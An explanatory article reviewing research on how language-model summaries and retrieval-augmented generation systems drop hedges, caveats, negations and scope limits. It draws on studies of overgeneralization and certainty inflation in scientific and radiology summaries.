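# How summarization and retrieval lose hedges, caveats and negations

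## What qualifiers do, and how a document becomes an answer

A qualifier is any word, phrase or sentence that limits a claim, such as "may", "in this sample" or "not". Scientific papers, medical records and contracts depend on qualifiers, because removing one often changes the claim. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize such texts and answer questions from them for many readers, and they often drop the qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that most of the models they tested stated research results more broadly than the original texts did. Because the output usually reads well, a reader who never opens the source has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

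### Four kinds of qualifier

An invented trial report can serve as the running example:

> In 212 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks. It did not reduce strokes. Patients with kidney disease were excluded.

Hypertension is high blood pressure, and systolic pressure is the upper of the two numbers in a reading. "May have" is a hedge, wording that makes a claim less certain. The 212 adults, their mild hypertension and the 12 weeks are scope restrictions, which state the people, conditions and period the finding applies to. "Did not reduce strokes" is a negation, wording that denies a claim. The sentence about kidney disease is a caveat, a separate statement of a limitation, exclusion, harm or weakness of evidence that applies to a claim elsewhere in the text.

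Each summary below, also invented, loses one kind of qualifier and keeps the rest.

| Lost | Summary | What a reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | In 212 adults with mild hypertension, drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks. It did not reduce strokes. Patients with kidney disease were excluded. | The trial established that the drug works. |
| Scope restriction | Drug A may lower systolic pressure by 4 mmHg. It does not reduce strokes. Patients with kidney disease were excluded. | The findings hold for people with severe hypertension, or with none, and for years of treatment. |
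| Caveat | In 212 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks. It did not reduce strokes. | The trial covered people with kidney disease like anyone else. |
| Negation | In 212 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks. It reduced strokes. Patients with kidney disease were excluded. | The drug prevents strokes. |

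Without its scope restrictions, the summary overstates the drug's benefits in one sentence and understates them in the next. Few of 212 people with mild hypertension would have a stroke within 12 weeks whatever they took, so such a trial could hardly have detected a benefit. "Does not reduce strokes" is therefore a much broader claim than the evidence supports. Deleting the whole sentence about strokes can also mislead, because a reader who knows that high blood pressure causes strokes may well wrongly assume that the drug reduced them.

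The types overlap. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) classes "exclude", "lack" and "fail" as implicit negation because they have a negative meaning without "not". By that definition, the kidney sentence is also a negation. It counts as a caveat here because it is separate from the claim it limits, so a summarizer can delete it without changing the wording of that claim.

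Hedges and scope restrictions are easier to confuse, since both weaken a claim. For *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated about 2,200 scientific findings from news stories and abstracts, judging both overall certainty and the certainty of particular aspects, including the conditions under which a finding holds. They marked fewer than 10% of those conditions as uncertain. Scientists mostly state the limits of a result with full confidence, and a phrase like "in adults with mild hypertension" restricts a claim without expressing doubt. The same study found that the number of hedge words in a sentence correlated only moderately (0.55) with how certain it seemed to readers. For example, the caveat "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" casts strong doubt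 on the causal claim without using a hedge word.

### Annotation before language models

Linguists have studied such wording since at least 1972, when George Lakoff introduced the term "hedging". Biomedical text miners later began studying it because their programs kept extracting as fact claims that the source had denied or only suggested. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) presents more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts, in which linguists marked every hedge and negation. About 13% of sentences in each kind of text contained a negation. Hedges appeared in 13% of sentences in the radiology reports, 18% in the abstracts and 19% in the full papers. A program that summarizes a biology paper therefore has to process a hedge in roughly one sentence in five, in addition to any caveats or scope restrictions.

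For each hedge or negation, the annotators marked a cue, the word that expresses it, and its scope, the stretch of text that the cue governs. (This differs from a scope restriction, which concerns patients, periods and conditions.) Their examples show why a word list cannot reliably identify hedges and negations. A radiologist who writes that swollen lymph nodes "cannot be completely excluded" uses two negative words to express a possibility. The word "or" signalled uncertainty in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports but 9% in the abstracts.

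Two years later the corpus supplied training data for a public competition, which Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) describe in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*. Twenty-three teams built hedge detectors. The competition ranked them by F-score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. The best score for spotting uncertain sentences was 86.4 out of 100 on biology papers and 60.2 on Wikipedia. The best score for marking both the cue and the exact words it governs was 57.3. The Wikipedia data remained difficult. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, reported a new top score of 70.2 with small neural networks.

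Vincze and colleagues wanted text-mining programs to discard uncertain and negated statements, or to store them apart from the facts. Unlike the programs in these projects, a summarizer has to keep the claim and its qualifier together.

### From document to answer

In the simplest arrangement, a user gives the model a whole document in a single call, and the model generates a summary piece by piece. If the word "may" is in the document but missing from the summary, the model dropped it while writing, because there was no other step.

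A single call to a language model cannot cover a large collection. Suppose a hospital holds ten thousand trial reports, including the one on drug A, and a doctor asks whether drug A lowers blood pressure. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches the collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the process into an indexing phase, which runs in advance, and a generation phase, which runs for every question.

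**Splitting.** The system first converts each document to plain text and cuts it into chunks, which it indexes and retrieves as units. Developers normally let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a passage cut off in one chunk can appear whole in the next. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide for developers, the company's service defaults to chunks of 800 tokens, each sharing 400 with the next. A token is a word or part of a word. With those settings, a passage of up to 400 tokens will always fit whole into some chunk, but two sentences more than 800 tokens apart will never share one, so splitting can separate a claim from its caveat.

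**Embedding.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The system stores the vectors in a database.

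**Search.** The same embedding model turns the doctor's question into a vector, and the database returns the chunks closest to it. OpenAI illustrates the benefit of matching by meaning with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but has a semantic similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a word overlap of 40% but a semantic similarity of only 28%. Exact words still matter for names, codes and numbers, so the pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) searches a keyword index as well as the embeddings.

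Some systems also rewrite the question before they search, and the rewrite can drop a qualifier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials, and the rewritten query, "safety regulations for hazardous materials", omits the restriction to transport.

**Reranking.** Vector search is fast because the system computes the chunks' vectors before it receives the question. A reranker is a slower model that takes the question and a candidate chunk and scores how well they fit, so the system runs it only on a shortlist. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps the five best chunks for each question. The file search tool in OpenAI's Assistants documentation passes on at most 20 by default.

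**Generation.** Finally, the system pastes the surviving chunks and the question into a prompt. In its experiments, *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave GPT-5 five chunks in document order and a one-line instruction to answer the question from the context. The prompt template did not mention limitations or exclusions.

The model in a RAG system thus works from a few excerpts. As Kim and colleagues point out, no model, however capable, can make up for relevant information that the search failed to retrieve. A missing caveat can therefore have two causes: the model received the kidney sentence and left it out, or the search never returned the chunk that contained it. A better writing model might fix only the first problem, so anyone repairing the system has to check the retrieved chunks before concluding that the model is at fault.

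Larger input limits let models read longer documents whole, but some documents still have to be split. *ChunkRank* (2026) reports that limits grew from 128,000 tokens in GPT-4 to 10 million in Llama 4 Scout, and argues that splitting is still necessary, partly because longer inputs make each call more expensive.

### Truth, faithfulness and calibration

Better trials could settle whether the summary "Drug A lowers systolic pressure" is true. The summary is unfaithful either way, because faithfulness depends only on the source, and the summary leaves out the source's "may have" and its sample of 212 people. Calibration is a property of the model, which is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims to which it assigns an 80% probability are correct.

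A summary can easily be true and come from a well-calibrated model but still misreport its source. A model's training data might include twenty other trials of drug A that justify its 95% confidence that the drug works. If it then writes "lowers" in a summary of this one trial, the statement is true, but it misreports what the trial found, which is what the doctor wanted to know.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished truth from faithfulness to the source in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of the summarizers of that time. One system summarized a news article about a London mayoral election and added the year 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article. However, over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the source was wrong.

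*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction formally using entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A summary sentence is supported if the document entails it, and contradicting if the document entails its denial. If the document entails neither, the sentence is "out-dependent" when the document and outside knowledge together entail it, and fabricated when they don't. "Drug A reduced strokes" contradicts the invented trial report. "Drug A lowered systolic pressure", without the hedge, is fabricated if no other evidence supports it and out-dependent if a later trial proved it. Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,044 summary sentences and found that even leading models such as GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of theirs. Averaged over the models, another 9% or so were out-dependent.

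Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, distinguish the certainty a claim expresses from both its factual truth and its calibration. They call preserving a source's degree of certainty "epistemic faithfulness". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, study a different property with a similar name, "faithful calibration", which is the match between a model's hedging words and its own internal confidence. They estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers don't contradict the original. This test involves no source document, so a model could pass it perfectly and still strip every "may" from a radiology report.

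Faithfulness itself has a loose and a strict reading, and dropped qualifiers often fall between them. A common score for RAG systems, as Kim and colleagues define it, splits an answer into single statements and computes

faithfulness = statements supported by the retrieved chunks ÷ all statements in the answer.

The summary that omits the kidney caveat makes two statements, one about blood pressure and one about strokes. The source supports both, so the score is a perfect 1.0. Some instructions to human annotators are just as lenient. Under those in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as factually consistent even if it omits specific details or substitutes broader terms, provided that it maintains the original information. That rule is sensible for most details, because a summary has to leave some out, but it is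 much less safe when the detail is a qualifier. The strict reading depends on what a reader would come to believe, and a patient with kidney disease who reads only the summary would believe something that the trial gives no grounds for.

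## Scope: from a study's sample to a general claim

The invented trial of drug A supports a claim about 212 adults with mild hypertension. A summary overgeneralizes if its claim is broader than the one in its source, for example if it extends this trial's result to everyone with high blood pressure. Peters and Chin-Yee ran what they believe is the first systematic test of how often language models do this. Their results look alarming, but how alarming they should be depends on what they counted as a broader claim.

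### How the test worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and half from four broader science journals, including *Nature*. All 100 full articles reported clinical studies. The researchers began in January 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They gave every model a plain request for a summary, and gave some models additional versions that told them to work step by step or to avoid inaccuracies.

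Two coders then classed each source text and summary as "generalized" or "restricted". They classed a text as generalized if it made even one broad claim about the results, and a claim could be broad in any of three ways.

The general claim could be a generic, a sentence about a whole category without a quantifier such as "most" or "75%". One abstract reported that among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin did. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, omitting the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period.

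A summary can generalize a study's result by changing the past tense to the present. In a study of coffee and heart rhythm, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature beats than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This change is classed as a generalization on the reasoning that the past tense ties a result to the people in the study, while the present tense extends it to people in general.

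A summary could also recommend an action. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already have heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned this into advice that the diet "should be considered".

That last change is slight because the abstract was already close to a recommendation, but other changes discard much more. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, both of the once-weekly doses tested controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. This summary and the coffee summary are coded the same way.

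The coders applied their criteria consistently. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where each came from, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Peters and Chin-Yee report blinding only this researcher, so the two main coders may have known which texts a model had written.

### From counts to scores

The main measure compares how common generalized conclusions are in the summaries and in their sources:

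overall overgeneralization = share of summaries with generalized conclusions − share of source texts with generalized conclusions.

A generalized conclusion appeared in 20% of the 100 medical abstracts and in 89% of the summaries LLaMA 3.3 wrote of them with the plain prompt. The score is the difference, 69 percentage points.

This is a net figure. LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of 2, which again gives 69. Only 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions to begin with, so the model broadened 71 of the 80 it could have. Broadening and narrowing can also cancel out in a net score. Claude 2 scored slightly below zero on the full set of 200 abstracts because it broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13.

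The choice of abstracts also affects the scores. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had generalized conclusions, 20 in the medical half and 88 in the half from the wider science journals, so a model had almost no room to broaden the science abstracts further. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.5 points on all 200 abstracts but 30 on the medical half. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models only on the medical half, so a fair comparison of old and new models has to use the medical figures throughout.

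For the older models, the paper also breaks the shifts down by type, but those figures do not add up to the totals. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 41 summaries that were broader than their abstracts. The breakdown lists 51 shifts to a generic, 41 to the present tense and 5 to a recommendation. Some overlap is natural because one summary can contain several shifts, but the generics count alone exceeds the total, as it does in most columns. The tense count equals the total in every column.

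The paper does not explain this, but the reason may be that its definitions make every generic a present-tense sentence. If nearly all the broad claims the coders found were in the present tense, then "generalized" meant much the same as "present tense" in practice. A summary could still add a generic to an abstract that already had another present-tense claim, which would push the count of generics above the total. On this reading, the scores largely record whether a model changed "lowered" to "lowers". This reading would also help explain why so few medical abstracts counted as generalized, since leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results. The paper's statement that shifts to generics were the most frequent kind is hard to rely on until someone recounts them.

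### Differences between models

The table lists the scores for the 100 medical abstracts with the plain prompt, from lowest to highest. The last two columns come from a regression that also includes the other prompts and, for the four older models, the non-medical abstracts.

| Model | Generalized conclusions | Overall score (points) | Odds ratio against the abstracts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
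| Claude 2 | 19% | −1 | 0.9 | 0.685 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 11 | 1.3 | 0.587 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 14 | 1.7 | 0.058 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.064 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | 21 | 2.4 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 26 | 3.2 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 30 | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | 31 | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 45 | 9.0 | below 0.001 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 69 | 39 | below 0.001 |

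Odds ratios are easy to misread. The odds here are the number of texts with a generalized conclusion divided by the number without one. They were 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, for the medical abstracts and 89 ÷ 11, or about 8.1, for LLaMA 3.3's summaries. The odds ratio is therefore about 32, even though the share of generalized texts was only about four and a half times as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

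Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models broadened conclusions significantly. However, they had set a threshold of 0.025 for this analysis to allow for running several tests, and only five models met it, since ChatGPT-4.5's p-value was 0.047.

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and the researchers recommend Claude for summarizing science. The evidence is fairly good for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 of the 80 restricted abstracts and had nearly the same results as ChatGPT-4.5, a model the researchers count among those that overgeneralize. With only 100 summaries from each of these two models, the test could easily miss a moderate tendency to overgeneralize. Claude's scores also rose with each version.

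The paper's finding that newer models did worse needs a similar caution. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 clearly scored higher for overgeneralization than every earlier model tested. But with the plain prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, and DeepSeek scored higher than those two only with the other two prompts. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences rewards broad and confident answers, but they did not test this. They did test settings and prompts, and found, surprisingly, that asking for accuracy tended to make the overgeneralization worse.

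### Comparison with human summaries

People overgeneralize too. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists automatically extend findings from a sample to a population without first considering whether the data allow it. Whether models overgeneralize more than people therefore depends on which people they are compared with.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds that a model's summary contained such a conclusion were 6.72 times the odds for an article and 4.85 times (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) the odds for an expert's summary.

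The figure of 4.85 is an average across very different systems. The paper's coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for this comparison. The ratios were between 3 and 6.5 for three separate runs of ChatGPT-4, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA models. The human side is also narrow, because *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other specialists. The researchers acknowledge that a university press office with an incentive to promote its findings might overgeneralize far more.

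Some coverage of the study supports that suspicion. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely to oversimplify than human experts in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries and included no Llama model. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's employer, puts the share of "inaccurate conclusions" at up to 73%. That figure is how often LLaMA 3.3 broadened conclusions under its worst prompt, and nobody had checked whether those conclusions were inaccurate.

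### Later models

All ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates above are historical. Nobody appears to have systematically repeated the coding on later models.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) is the nearest recent evidence on overgeneralization. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main failing of all three models. That category would presumably include claims that extend a trial's findings beyond the kinds of patients it studied, but it would also include invented side effects, so the study does not show how often the models overgeneralized.

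*AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay by Grawitch, describes an informal retest of Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The shifts described in the study did not reliably appear. One article is far too little to establish a trend, as Grawitch says, but the result is a reason not to assume that current models behave like those of early 2025.

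### Is a broader claim an error?

Grawitch's main objection, which would apply even if every later model behaved the same way, is that the study's method can detect departures from an abstract's wording but cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Authors write abstracts to be brief and defensible, while readers want a summary to make sense of the research, which takes some interpretation. If summaries are judged against the abstract, any interpretation that goes beyond it counts as a mistake, even an inference that the authors draw in the discussion section of the same paper.

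Philosophers of science have also defended generics. Claveau and Girard (2019), in *Generic Generalizations in Science*, argue that many statements usually understood as laws that hold "other things being equal" are really generics. If so, science could hardly do without them. Chin-Yee (2023), in *Generalizations in Clinical Trials*, had himself written that generalizations in medical research can inform as well as mislead. DeJesus and colleagues (2019) found generics in the title, highlights or abstract of almost 90% of the research papers they sampled.

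Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generics are legitimate when the evidence supports them, and that members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. They also say that they did not assess whether any of the broader claims was warranted. They argue that a user who asks only for a summary of a text should get one that keeps its scope, because the text's authors may have avoided a broader claim on purpose. A summary that broadens the claim can therefore be unfaithful to the text even if the broader claim is true.

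Compared with full articles, which included a discussion section, their summaries still had several times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion. This counts against part of Grawitch's case, because the gap should have closed if it arose only because abstracts are too cautious a standard.

The treatment of tense is the weakest part of the design. A doctor would lose important information if a summary of the dulaglutide trial omitted the doses and the 26 weeks. It is less clear what a reader loses when "did not increase" becomes "does not increase", and that question matters a lot if tense accounts for most of the scores.

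### How readers interpret generics

A generic sentence is not equivalent to one with "all", "some" or "most", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains. "Books are paperbacks" is false, for example, although "books are usually paperbacks" is true. In experiments by Cimpian and colleagues (2010) about imaginary animals called lorches, participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them. Participants who were instead given the sentence inferred that over 90% did. These results suggest that a writer can make a generic claim on modest evidence and readers can take it to cover nearly all cases.

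Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, tested whether the past tense prevents this. They wrote three versions of each of 18 real news headlines about health research. For example, one version was "Plasma therapy helps critically ill Covid-19 patients", and the other two replaced "helps" with "helped" or "helps some". Each of 101 adults saw one version of every headline and estimated, among other things, what percentage of the people concerned would benefit.

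The average estimate was 54.2% for the generic headlines and 55.0% for the past-tense ones. Only the word "some" made a difference, lowering the estimate to 50.0%. Ratings of importance and guesses about the size of the study followed the same pattern. Clelland and Haigh conclude that changing the tense is not enough and that writers need to state the limits of a finding explicitly.

For lay readers, a model that changes "helped" to "helps" may therefore do little harm. The result does not show that the other shifts are harmless, because the past-tense headlines were as vague as the generic ones about which patients benefited.

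### Laypeople, scientists and models

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) put the same question to scientists and to newer models. They surveyed 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also ran the survey 50 times on each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

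Each participant saw 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each conclusion appeared in one of three forms: as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants saw six conclusions in each form. They rated every conclusion from 1 to 5 on how broadly it applied to people, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

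Across all groups, the past tense lowered the rating for breadth by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. This seems to conflict with Clelland and Haigh's result, but the sample included experts, who were more sensitive to tense. The drop from generic to past tense was 0.49 points larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and 0.24 points larger among biomedical researchers. Past-tense claims also seemed slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, so writers are unlikely to lose readers' trust by using the past tense.

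The groups also differed over the generics themselves. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generic conclusions were from those of laypeople.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

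Both models were less cautious than laypeople, who were less cautious than scientists in the relevant fields. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. Using the past tense lowered the models' ratings for breadth less than laypeople's, if at all.

Scientists distinguished generic claims from past-tense ones more sharply than laypeople did. This weakens one defence of generics, that omitting the limits does no harm because scientists understand them anyway. If scientists automatically read "statins reduce the risk" as "statins reduced the risk in these trials", they should have rated the two versions about equally. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts notice the broader claim and distrust it. It is less clear why scientists still write so many generics. Brevity probably plays a part, and so might a mistaken belief that readers will supply the missing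 limits.

The researchers also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 runs, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use, but DeepSeek chose it in only 2.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write generics because they rate them as credible and broadly true, but their data are correlational, and rating a sentence is a different task from summarizing a paper. The high ratings may be justified in some cases. DeepSeek often cited related findings or scientific consensus to support its answers, and a model trained on a large literature may have better grounds than a layperson for rating a general claim about statins as credible. It would still be wrong to attribute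 that claim to a single trial.

The survey has other limits. It showed each conclusion without the rest of the article, and its question about breadth did not distinguish what a sentence claims from what the reader believes. According to the researchers, all its human participants were from Western countries.

Even so, the findings have led Peters and colleagues to doubt a remedy that two of them had proposed a year earlier, which was to make models report results in the past tense. Laypeople read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than the scientists did, so a summary that keeps its source's past tense can still lead the public to overgeneralize. Explicit limits may work better, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the word "some". Neither experiment measured what readers believe when a summary omits a dose, a time limit or a group of patients.

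## Certainty: how "may" becomes "is"

A summary can keep every dose, time limit and patient group from its source and still overstate how sure the researchers were. "May help adults" leaves open whether a drug works, while "helps some adults" means that it does work, but only for part of the population. Dropping "may" is certainty inflation, or stating a claim with more certainty than the source does, and dropping "some" is overgeneralization. Either can happen without the other, as when a summary of the invented trial keeps "may" but omits the mild hypertension.

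Belem and colleagues tested how often models change the certainty of what they rewrite. In one of their examples, researchers had concluded that 12 weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in elderly women with type 2 diabetes and vitamin D deficiency. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" abdominal fat, and kept both the 12 weeks and the description of the women. This claim is firmer than the original, but Peters and Chin-Yee would probably have coded it as restricted because it uses the past tense and specifies which patients were studied.

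### Defining the change

Suppose that c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in a rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

If δ is positive, the model has inflated the certainty, and if δ is negative, the model has deflated it. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which either happens:

certainty distortion = (inflated rewrites + deflated rewrites) ÷ all rewrites.

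Nobody can measure c(x) directly from a sentence, so Belem and colleagues estimated only the direction and rough size of the change. They showed an LLM judge (gpt-5.4-mini) the source and the rewrite, without saying which was which, and asked which stated its main finding more confidently. The judge answered on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then again with the texts swapped. If the two answers favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie. The judge's answers tracked the average human opinion more closely than a typical human annotator's did.

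The science data were 397 single-sentence findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical data were 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports, which the models paraphrased or simplified for a patient. The researchers chose half of these sentences for expressing uncertainty. Most sentences in such reports sound certain, so the rates below do not describe an average report.

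### Results for single sentences

The table shows the percentage of rewrites that distorted certainty in each task. The last two columns give the ratio of inflated to deflated rewrites, so a value above 1 means the model inflated certainty more often.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
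| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it in both science and radiology. On science, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama erred about equally in both directions. On radiology, gpt-5.4-nano inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it, while Llama deflated it more often than it inflated it.

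The 75% rate includes every shift the judge could detect, however slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge rated clearly different, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The rate therefore depends heavily on how large a shift must be to count. The direction is fairly stable, since four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it under the stricter count.

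The results also depend on the judge. With an older classifier that scores each text separately, the rates were 25% to 42% on science and 3% to 13% on radiology, and Llama inflated the certainty of radiology sentences far more often than it deflated it. The researchers consider this classifier less sensitive because it gives nearly all confident sentences the same high score. Even so, Llama's apparent caution on radiology might come from the judge rather than the model.

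One report in the radiology data listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible cause of an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treatment before ruling out other possible causes.

Compared with paraphrasing, news rewriting raised distortion for every model, and most for Claude Haiku, by 26.7 points. Much of this came from the conventions of science journalism. One source sentence began "These studies provide evidence that" and went on to say that growth factors could make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini's was nearly identical. The rewrite by gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence", which helps explain why its distortion rate rose so little.

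Radiology had lower rates than science in every model. Belem and colleagues suggest that models reproduce familiar, more confident phrasings of general scientific claims because many such claims appear in their training data, which has no information about an individual patient's lungs. The prompts may be a simpler part of the explanation. The science paraphrasing prompt included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages models to replace words like "suggests". The radiology paraphrasing prompt had no such instruction, and the radiology simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

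### Ceilings and shorter sentences

Some of the imbalance could come from the sample. A heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain, so a sample full of hedges would show more inflation than deflation even if a model changed certainty at random.

To check this, Belem and colleagues had the judge compare source sentences with one another, then used the results to rank them by certainty. They compared the most hedged quarter with the most confident quarter. Because these groups are equal in size, they reasoned that an unbiased model should strengthen hedged sentences about as often as it weakens confident ones. On science, every model except gpt-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the hedged findings, and the models weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones. On radiology, models strengthened 25% to 30% of the hedged sentences, and all but Llama weakened fewer than 16% of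 the confident ones.

The groups have equal numbers of sentences, but those sentences may not have equal room to shift in certainty. In the radiology ranking, sample sentences from the middle group have certainty scores of roughly 0.1 to 1.3, those from the confident group 5 to 8, and those from the hedged group less than 0.005. Because the scores work as ratios, the hedged sentences are much further from the middle than the confident ones are. The top of the science ranking provides better evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. Claude Haiku and Gemini inflated about 20% of the most confident findings, although a ceiling should have made these the hardest to inflate. In one of them, participants "perceived" that advertisements broke an advertising code, and Claude wrote that they had "identified" the violations.

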